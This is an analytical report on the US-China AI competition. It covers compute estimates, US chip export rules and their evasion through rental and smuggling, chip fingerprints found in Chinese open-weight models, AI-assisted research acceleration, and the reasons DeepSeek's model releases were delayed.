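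*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. If a test has a maximum score, every developer whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially will eventually approach it, so the gap closes. On most measures without a maximum, the gap persists. The exceptions rise extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

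Two models that perform almost equally well on single steps can differ widely on long tasks. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without one. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises its success rate on a single step only from 99% to 99.5%, but doubles the length of task it has an even chance of finishing without a mistake, to 138 steps. Under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A Chinese model could therefore match an American one on short exam questions and still fall well behind on long agent tasks.

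Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can hold a rival back indefinitely only where ever-higher performance matters. Where a fixed level is enough, controls only delay the rival, though the gap grows before it shrinks and may take a long time to close. Leading companies can also keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else. The paper supports the view that efficiency can stand in for scale in many practical uses of AI, but it gives little reason to expect a Chinese lab to take the lead in uses where ever-higher performance matters.

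### AI systems that speed up research

The three positions developed when people did nearly all AI research. If a leading lab's own models now do much of that work, its methods could improve faster than other labs', and R could grow even if the chip gap didn't.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

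The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case.

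The evidence from public models is less clear. The think tank IFP, which favours tighter chip controls, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, and that only the internal models rule that out.

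In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, it was catching up with another lab's method, and its acceleration can be explained without assuming that AI researchers caused it.

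OpenAI's pretraining record shows an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), uses figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

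AI assistance isn't the only possible cause of the acceleration either. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then within a few months applied two years of ordinary human research, along with compute it hadn't been able to use well. If so, the acceleration would be partly a one-off. That wouldn't help the efficiency case, because a lab needs a great deal of spare compute to catch up this way.

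### Who gains from faster research

AI-assisted research may favour richer labs because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so extra labour alone brings limited gains. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double the company's overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain.

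Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on both inputs:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose two labs have equally good staff, but one has a tenth of the other's research compute. If people do all the work, the lab with less compute improves its methods about 2.8 times (10^0.45) more slowly. If AI agents do the work, that lab also has a tenth of the labour, because the agents run on chips, and its methods improve ten times more slowly.

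The exponents are assumptions, and the calculation ignores what labs learn from each other. Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as its researchers sped up, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This strengthens the compute argument because it attributes more of the speed-up to chips that Chinese labs find hard to get.

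Faster research at one lab produces methods that others can use. For example, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI released its first. Chinese labs can also use AI agents in their own research, including American ones accessed through resellers and their own open models. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that competitors could use at least some of it.

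Leading labs are trying to keep their methods from spreading. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it credited the model's gains to human researchers and withheld the details as sensitive, according to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Reasoning models spread quickly partly because other labs could see a new kind of product and imitate it, but those labs have fewer clues to work from when the advance is a better pretraining recipe.

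The lag formula shows how much depends on the speed of diffusion. Suppose the leader starts with a tenfold advantage and then doubles its pace, so that its effective compute grows 144-fold a year (12 × 12) instead of 12-fold. After two years, the gap depends on when the follower speeds up too:

| When the follower speeds up | Leader's advantage | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
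| Never | 1,440-fold | 18 months | 35 months |
| On reaching the level at which the leader sped up | 100-fold | 11 months | 11 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 10-fold | 6 months | 6 months |

If the follower never speeds up, the backward-looking lag stays at 11 months for most of the first year. During that time the follower is reaching levels that the leader passed before speeding up, so this lag doesn't reflect the leader's new pace. After one year the backward-looking lag is only 12 months, while the forward-looking lag has more than doubled to 23 months. Anthropic's speed-up dates from about October 2025, and part of it is visible only in unreleased models. Epoch AI and others therefore measured the 2026 lags too early to show whether AI-assisted research is widening the leaders' advantage.

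The lag could stay steady if Chinese labs get the same boost once their own models become good enough. They would then repeat the leader's progress 11 months later, in line with the third position, although the gap in effective compute would have grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. But to get that boost, they would also need the chips to run large numbers of agents and test the agents' ideas.

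## How much compute Chinese labs have

How much Chinese labs owe to efficiency depends on the size of the compute gap, which outsiders can only estimate. Chinese labs seldom say how many chips they use, and any that got chips by breaking US rules have good reason to hide them.

The most recent estimate for individual labs comes from *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which Pilz and Khan published with the Institute for Progress (IFP) in December 2026. They measure compute in B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300 chips that would supply the same processing power. By their estimate, the top five US developers average 1.37 million each and the top five Chinese developers average 130,000. The ratio is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 6 and 18. If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that range implies an expected lag of about nine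 to 14 months. Pilz and Khan favour tighter chip controls, and their case is stronger if the US lead is large but leaks could erode it.

Compute varies widely among the five Chinese developers. Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than half of their total. The average US developer has about four times as much as Seed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay by Parrack (2026) for the research group Forethought, gives a similar ratio of about 3.5 to 1 between a leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart. The other four Chinese developers average about 75,000, an 18th of the US average. DeepSeek has about 35,000, or a 39th.

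The ratio also depends on how one converts different chips into a common unit. Processing power largely determines how fast a chip can train a model or process a long prompt. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip fetches data from its memory, often matters more when a model generates text, because the chip must fetch the model's active parameters and the KV cache again for each new token. The table gives rough conversions based on Nvidia's specifications.

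| Chip | B300-equivalents by processing power | B300-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| H100 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| H200 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B300 | 1 | 1 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with little processing power but a lot of memory bandwidth. A hundred H20s equal six B300s in processing power and 50 in memory bandwidth. Because of chips like this, Chinese labs look better supplied when compute is measured by bandwidth, and Pilz and Khan's ratio falls to about 6. This lower ratio may be the better guide to labs' capacity for serving customers and for reinforcement learning, since both consist largely of generating text.

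### Export rules from 2022 to 2026

US rules have shaped which chips Chinese companies own, and the rules have changed direction several times.

- **October 2022:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose processing power was similar.
- **October 2023:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* extended the ban to the H800. Nvidia then turned to the H20.
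- **January to July 2025:** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. In April the Trump administration blocked the H20, and in July it reversed that decision.
- **January 2026:** BIS moved the much stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers have to certify that the US has enough supply, arrange independent testing in the US and guard against remote use by others. The text in the Federal Register (2026) keeps the presumption of denial for shipments to China from third countries.
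- **November 2026:** BIS restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad.

Before November, Chinese companies could often rent advanced chips that they couldn't buy. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips, keep them in its own data centre and rent them to a Chinese lab over the internet.

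The new rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said it would keep companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

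989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A supplier can't avoid it by dividing a cluster among several sites, because the rule counts the chips in data centres that work as a single system together. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for buyers to divert chips. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file reports.

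Another exemption may matter more for ByteDance. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and TikTok runs on such a system. Enforcing the rule will therefore depend partly on whether officials can tell a cluster that ranks videos from one that trains a language model.

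### Where the chips come from

Part of China's stock dates from before the bans. CSIS estimates that part at 790,000 H800s and similar chips. These are equivalent to at most about 320,000 B300s, or fewer if many of them were weaker models. Labs can use these chips for years, but they will fall further behind American fleets as newer chips arrive. China also has H20s, licensed H200s and Chinese-made chips. The best Chinese chip performs about 60% as well as an H100 in DeepSeek's tests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia products that comply with the rules were running short in China.

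Overseas rental probably provides about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, reaches a similar result using a different method. King projects that the compute Chinese companies own in 2026 is less than 5% of what the US owns, and estimates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could raise China's total by over 60%. With a 60% increase, rental would make up three eighths of the total. King calls the true amount unknown, so this estimate illustrates how large rental could be and only weakly confirms the one-third figure.

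The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, were being installed in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, for ByteDance to rent. If they are roughly as powerful as B300s, they equal a tenth of Seed's estimated compute and slightly exceed all of DeepSeek's.

This supply was already tightening before the government acted. Nvidia told its overseas cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China, according to Downing. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule took effect, according to a SemiAnalysis count that the news site AIAIAI.FYI reports in *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may train at home and use foreign data centres for inference.

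Chinese labs also benefit from chips that they neither own nor rent. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. When a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the lab that developed the model gains a user without using its own compute for inference, though it may earn nothing from that user.

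Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. At the ByteDance project's price per chip, that would be about 36,000 chips. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centres, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation and that Singapore investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. According to a headline in The Information, Nvidia sales to China connected with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, total more than $7 billion.

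Megaspeed shows why rented and smuggled chips are hard to tell apart. A chip is rented if it serves a Chinese customer from Malaysia and smuggled if it is in Shenzhen, but sales records from Singapore may not show where it ended up. The difference hardly affects estimates of what Chinese labs can train, as long as researchers count each chip once. It matters a great deal for forecasts, because the November rule can cut off Chinese users' access to a data centre in Malaysia but not to a server in Shenzhen.

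Black-market prices suggest that smugglers have not kept up with demand. By November, the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million, according to Downing. But a high price would also attract more smugglers, so it isn't a measure of how many chips are getting through.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the US advantage range from about fivefold to almost fiftyfold. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers count.

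*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, estimates that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Azhar and Petrovic, who were in a group that visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations, put China's deployable compute at an eighth of the US level. Huxiu reproduces their account in *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026).

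*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a consultancy that studies China, compares all compute in the US with all the compute Chinese firms can use. An earlier analysis by the Institute for Progress covers only chips made in 2026 and assumes that none reach China through exports or smuggling.

| Source | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Average of top five developers in each country, 2026 | 10-fold |
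| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips in each country, 2024 | 5-fold |
| Huxiu | Deployable compute in each country, 2026 | 8-fold |
| Parrack | AI compute in each country, 2026 | 9-fold |
| King | Compute each country owns, 2026 | over 20-fold |
| Rhodium Group | US compute against all that Chinese firms can use, 2027 | 6- to 7-fold |
| Institute for Progress | Chips made in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21- to 49-fold |

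King's figure is high mainly because it leaves out rental. Adding three rented units to China's five would reduce the advantage from 20-fold to about 12-fold. The Institute for Progress gets an even higher figure because new production favours the US more than the accumulated stock does, and China's stock includes hundreds of thousands of chips from before the bans. Its range also depends on number formats. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which makes them much faster on paper than with 8-bit numbers, but labs can't do all of their work at such low precision. The same analysis found that unrestricted H200 exports would have cut the advantage to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, so its headline figure reflects export policy as much as chip stocks.

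Rhodium forecasts a sixfold compute gap in 2027, which would widen to 12-fold if the US enforced limits on remote access and smuggling and withdrew its H200 licences. If US compute is the same in both cases, the three measures together would halve the compute available to Chinese firms.

SemiAnalysis uses a different unit altogether. It says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the conversion depends on the type of chip. Suppose each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, and each B300 about two:

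- If all were H100s: about 1.07 million chips, or 430,000 B300-equivalents.
- If all were B300s: about 750,000 B300-equivalents.

Pilz and Khan's five Chinese developers have a total of about 650,000 B300-equivalents, including compute they rent abroad. The restricted chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate could alone equal most or all of that. Both estimates can be right if many of those chips belong to cloud companies, state bodies and smaller firms. If most of them went to the top five, Pilz and Khan's central figure is too low, although their interval allows for a higher one. A ratio of 6 would mean about 1.1 million B300-equivalents for the five.

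National totals are also a poor measure of how much compute is available for research. According to Huxiu, inference for consumers and businesses takes up more than half of China's compute. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed about nine quadrillion tokens in February 2026, over twice as many as the main Western providers. If these figures are right, China is further behind in research compute than in chips, unless American labs devote a similar share of their compute to customers.

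### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported signs that four Chinese labs had used Blackwell chips. Will DePue found these signs by examining open-weight models. The US requires a licence to export those chips to China, and nobody has reported that it granted one.

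The method relies on the random numbers that developers fill a model with before training. Software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. A chip's processing units share this work, so the position of each number in the model depends on the seed and on how many units the chip has. The H800 has 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers, but a faint statistical trace of the original pattern survives in the published weights.

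DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for starting patterns that matched these traces. In a search that large, the best match arising by luck should reach about eight sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest match for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, so chance can't plausibly explain these matches.

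| Lab | Earlier model with older Nvidia pattern | First models with Blackwell pattern | Blackwell chips needed to train them (best estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

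The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, shares K3's seed, so Moonshot may have made it by post-training K3 further. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has mostly older weights but contains a small part with a Blackwell pattern, which suggests that Moonshot was using Blackwell chips before it released K3.

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct every time. He also reproduced the patterns in V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips. The only other explanation he found for them was specially configured AMD hardware, which the US also restricts. He ruled it out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the others.

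The evidence for access to Blackwell chips is therefore strong, but it is an inference that the labs also used them for training. A lab could create a model's starting weights on one Blackwell chip and train the model on something else. Labs have little reason to do that, since it is simpler to start a model on the cluster that will train it, and the tests on known models support the assumption that they use the same chips for both. The estimates of chip numbers depend on that assumption. They also assume that each run used 35% of the chips' theoretical speed and lasted two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips.

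The traces also don't show where the chips were or how the labs got them. DeepSeek or Moonshot could have smuggled them into China or rented them in Malaysia. Many lawyers and analysts thought such renting was legal at the time. In the text of the November rule, regulators dispute the legality of some earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls their assertions contestable. Either way, the labs would need a licence to repeat any of these training runs in a foreign data centre, because the best estimate for each run is above the new threshold of about 330 B200s.

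The method also can't distinguish an H800 that a lab bought legally from a smuggled H100, because H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same pattern. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all had this older pattern. That is evidence that Chinese labs can still build large models without Blackwell chips, although a new release built on old weights would keep the old pattern even if the lab had since changed its hardware.

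### Efficiency or uncounted compute

If Chinese labs have more chips than outsiders think, some of their apparent efficiency is uncounted compute. Azhar and Petrovic's estimate of that efficiency, for example, depends on how far China trails in compute. They reason that a country whose compute trails by two to three years should have models about that far behind. Since Chinese models trail by only six to eight months, they conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. They compare the labs to Toyota, which overtook Detroit's carmakers after learning to work with scarce resources.

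That multiple is only as reliable as the compute estimate behind it. If the labs had twice the estimated compute, the unexplained gain would fall to between 2 and 3.5 times. An error of that size is realistic, since by Rhodium's figures a count that left out compute rented abroad, smuggled chips and licensed H200s would miss about half the total. Distillation could account for much of the remaining gain.

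DeepSeek's total is even more uncertain. According to its leaked minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips in mid-2026, or about 8,000 B300-equivalents if those chips were like H100s. Pilz and Khan's estimate of 35,000 B300-equivalents is more than four times as high. The difference may be because DeepSeek bought chips in the second half of the year, or because the minutes cover only chips that it owns.

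The Blackwell traces suggest that the lower figure is incomplete. According to the minutes, most of the 20,000 chips had arrived in the previous two months, so DeepSeek would have had fewer than 4,000 B300-equivalents when it released V4 in April. DePue's best estimates imply that training V4-Flash and V4-Pro took 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwell chips if the runs overlapped, which would have left almost none for experiments or serving customers. If the chip estimates are about right, DeepSeek probably trained the models one after the other or used compute not recorded in the minutes.

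Uncounted chips affect claims about how much a lab or country achieves with its total stock, because labs can use them for larger runs, more experiments and more attempts in reinforcement learning. They don't weaken the evidence that V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro with less than half the pretraining operations, since that estimate depends on the models' parameters and training text, not on the hardware.

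This weakens both the argument that Chinese labs have already overcome a tenfold or twentyfold shortage and the prediction that controls will soon leave them far behind, if that prediction is based on official limits rather than the chips labs actually have. The November rule may bring labs' actual supply closer to the official limits by cutting off rental, but it does not remove chips already in China.

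### Whether China could pool its chips

A country with less compute overall could still build the largest single AI project if it put most of its chips in one place. AI Futures Project examined this possibility in its scenario for the years to 2028. It started from estimates for 2024:

- The US has 75% of advanced AI chips and China has 15%, a fivefold gap.
- Google, probably the best-supplied American company, has about 15% of the world total. OpenAI has 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%.
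- China begins to merge its chips in 2026 and gives a single national project 10% of the world total.
- The leading American company grows to 15% or 20%, while US compute otherwise stays scattered.

The American leader would then have only 1.5 to two times as much compute as the Chinese project, even though the US as a whole had five times as much as China. The group expected China to stay three to six months behind and never quite catch up. It wants chip controls enforced much more strictly and argues that otherwise the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

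The next table tests the same idea with Pilz and Khan's more recent figures. It compares the average US developer, which has 1.37 million B300-equivalents, with different Chinese projects.

| Chinese project | B300-equivalents | Advantage of average US developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 35,000 | 39-fold |
| Average of the top five | 130,000 | 10-fold |
| ByteDance's Seed alone | 350,000 | 4-fold |
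| All five combined | 650,000 | 2-fold |

Pooling compute could plausibly bring a Chinese project much closer to the frontier. It would reduce a tenfold gap to about twofold, roughly what AI Futures Project expected. But the combined project would still have less than half the compute of an average US developer, and the largest US developer would be further ahead.

The estimates for 2026 show little sign of the merger that the scenario expected to begin that year. ByteDance has by far the most compute, and DeepSeek, the lab most often associated with Chinese AI, has only a tenth as much. The labs compete for customers, and more than half of China's compute goes to inference. To create a national project, the government would have to take chips from products that people use and that earn the labs their revenue.

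The chips would also be hard to combine. They include older Nvidia chips, newer ones and Chinese designs, spread over many sites in China and abroad. A large training run works best on matching chips with fast connections between them, so a pool of 650,000 B300-equivalents would be less useful for one run than 650,000 B300s at a single site. The pool would be more useful for experiments and for running AI agents, which labs can divide into many separate jobs. Including compute abroad would be harder than it was before November, because suppliers now need a licence for any large cluster that serves Chinese companies.

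Pooling might not change the next release much either. If DePue's estimates are right, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, a small fraction of what the five largest labs already have. More chips would let a lab train a much bigger model or test many more ideas, but Chinese labs can already gather enough for training runs of the current size without merging.

The US could respond by concentrating its own, larger supply of chips. In Parrack's example, the US has nine units of compute and China has one. If China devotes half a unit to AI research, a US project can match that with half a unit. The US then has 8.5 units left for running AI across its economy and armed forces, while China has 0.5, so the US advantage grows from ninefold to 17-fold.

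## Why DeepSeek's successors and other Chinese models came late

Chinese labs can gather enough chips for training runs of the current size, but several of their most important models have come out late or not at all. DeepSeek never released R2, the successor to R1 that it reportedly planned for May 2025, and it took 16 months after V3 to release another newly pretrained flagship. In late 2026 Z.ai missed the date for its next model, and Moonshot AI and Tencent expect longer waits for theirs. A shortage of compute could cause such delays, but so could a failed experiment, slow data work or a change of plan, and American labs with far more chips have also been late.

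### DeepSeek's releases after R1

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | Newly pretrained model |
| January 2025 | R1 | V3 with added training in reasoning |
| May 2025 | R1 update | Came out in the month planned for R2 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Further training of V3, with reasoning as an option |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | Same size as V3, with sparse attention |
| April 24, 2026 | V4 preview | Newly pretrained models, Pro and Flash |
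| August 13, 2026 | V4-Pro, official version | Better at agent tasks |
| September 10, 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Smallest model of a new design |
| October 17, 2026 | V4.1-Flash update | Cheaper agent tasks, better programming |

As far as outsiders know, DeepSeek never released a model called R2. It may no longer have needed the name. R1 was a separate reasoning model, while V3.1's hybrid mode let it either answer directly or reason first, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. V3.1 could therefore be considered R1's successor, released three months late under another name. But V3.1 and V3.2 both reused V3's pretraining, so neither shows that DeepSeek could train a larger model from scratch in 2025.

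The longer delay came between V3 and V4. DeepSeek released V3 less than eight months after V2, which came out in May 2024, but took twice as long to release V4.

DeepSeek soon replaced V4-Pro with a smaller model, V4.1-Flash. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) covered the official version of V4-Pro in mid-August. Four weeks later, DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1-Flash did better on performance, cost and speed, and that from September 14 it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash "until V4.1-Pro launches". DeepSeek gave no launch date, but 快科技, a Chinese technology news site, guessed mid to late October in *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026). V4.1-Pro doesn't appear to have come out by early December, which would mean that DeepSeek's own service has run without a flagship-sized model for almost three months.

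The same article cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is training a model with two trillion parameters and plans one with eight trillion. The first may be V4.1-Pro, and the second would have five times as many parameters as V4-Pro.

DeepSeek's next generation, V5, is still only a reported plan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, which cited several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes Huawei's Ascend 950 as the core training hardware. In October, a test file in one of DeepSeek's public code repositories contained three model names beginning with "deepseek-v5", but TMTPost's *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* notes that they may be placeholders. If the plan is real, DeepSeek will be trying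 again to train a model on Huawei chips, after reportedly failing to do so with R2.

### The failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips

The main account of DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips is *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, Financial Times, August 14, 2025). After R1 came out in January, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them but kept running into technical problems, and it couldn't complete a successful training run even with help from a team of engineers Huawei sent to its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei to run the finished model on Ascend.

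Everything in this account comes from unnamed people, and they don't all vouch for the same parts of it:

- Three people described the official encouragement, the technical problems and the return to Nvidia.
- Two people mentioned the Huawei engineers.
- One person called the chip problems the main reason R2 missed its May launch.
- Another person said that labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected.

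Olcott and Wu also report that Liang Wenfeng told colleagues he was dissatisfied with R2's progress and wanted more time to build a model that would keep the company in the lead. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei responded to the newspaper's request for comment, and DeepSeek doesn't seem to have confirmed or denied the story since. The many other articles about the episode add little evidence. For example, The Decoder and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) both rely on the Financial Times.

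Some public evidence fits the story. A week after the story appeared, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said on WeChat that the model's 8-bit number format suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips" (Fortune, 2025). Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, couldn't work with 8-bit numbers of this kind directly, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek had trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, so its engineers couldn't have moved that method to the 910C unchanged. This makes the reported trouble plausible, but it doesn't show that a training run failed.

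DePue found traces of Blackwell chips in both V4 models, which suggests that DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia hardware. But it hadn't given up on using Chinese chips to run its models. Before V4's release, it let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test the model, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

### Other explanations for R2

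A shortage of Nvidia chips is the most obvious alternative explanation. The US banned H20 sales to China from April to July 2025, and Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Fortune reports that Beijing moved to restrict purchases after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said China wouldn't get even America's third-best chips.

But this doesn't explain R2 well if R2 was the same kind of model as R1. R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours to make from V3. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek had trained V3 could do that much work in three days:

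147,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 72 hours

Even a model that needed ten times as much compute would have taken a month to train. The figures leave out failed attempts and experiments, and DeepSeek also needed chips to serve the many users R1 had attracted. Still, a chip shortage could have delayed R2 for long only if DeepSeek wanted a much bigger training run, probably with a new pretrained model, or had very few chips left for research. Losing the H20, a weak chip for training, would also have hurt DeepSeek's ability to serve R2 more than its ability to train it.

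Only one person in the Financial Times report cited slow data labelling as a cause of R2's delay, but Liang reportedly complained to investors in 2026 about a lack of labelled data, which gives the explanation some support. If such data was still scarce then, it was probably scarce when DeepSeek was working on R2.

Liang's dissatisfaction explains why DeepSeek didn't release what it had, but not why the model fell short. He could have been unhappy because the Ascend runs failed, because the data was late or because reinforcement learning on V3 was bringing smaller gains, so his dissatisfaction isn't evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

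The Ascend failure remains the best-supported reason DeepSeek missed the May date. Several people described it, and one who knew the situation called it the main cause. It is evidence that switching to Chinese chips delayed DeepSeek in 2025, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had too little compute overall. By this account, the company lost months because it followed official advice, and it had Nvidia chips to go back to.

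### Why V4 took 16 months

The Ascend episode can't account for most of V4's delay. By mid-August 2025 DeepSeek was already training on Nvidia chips again, and V4 came out more than eight months later.

The final training run was probably not the main cause of the delay either. V3's pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, and V4-Pro needed roughly three times as many operations. At the same speed, the old cluster would have finished in a little over five months. The actual run was probably shorter, since DePue assumes two to three months on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. That leaves about a year for other things, such as running experiments, redesigning the model or waiting for chips.

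DeepSeek's own papers offer only indirect evidence that a shortage of compute delayed its models. The V3.2 report attributes the model's narrower knowledge to limited training compute, so DeepSeek knew a year after V3 that reusing V3's pretraining was a weakness. The leaked minutes are also consistent with a shortage, because most of the chips they list arrived only after V4 came out. But the V3.2 report uses limited compute to explain a gap in quality, not a late release, and DeepSeek has never published a schedule that would show it waiting for hardware.

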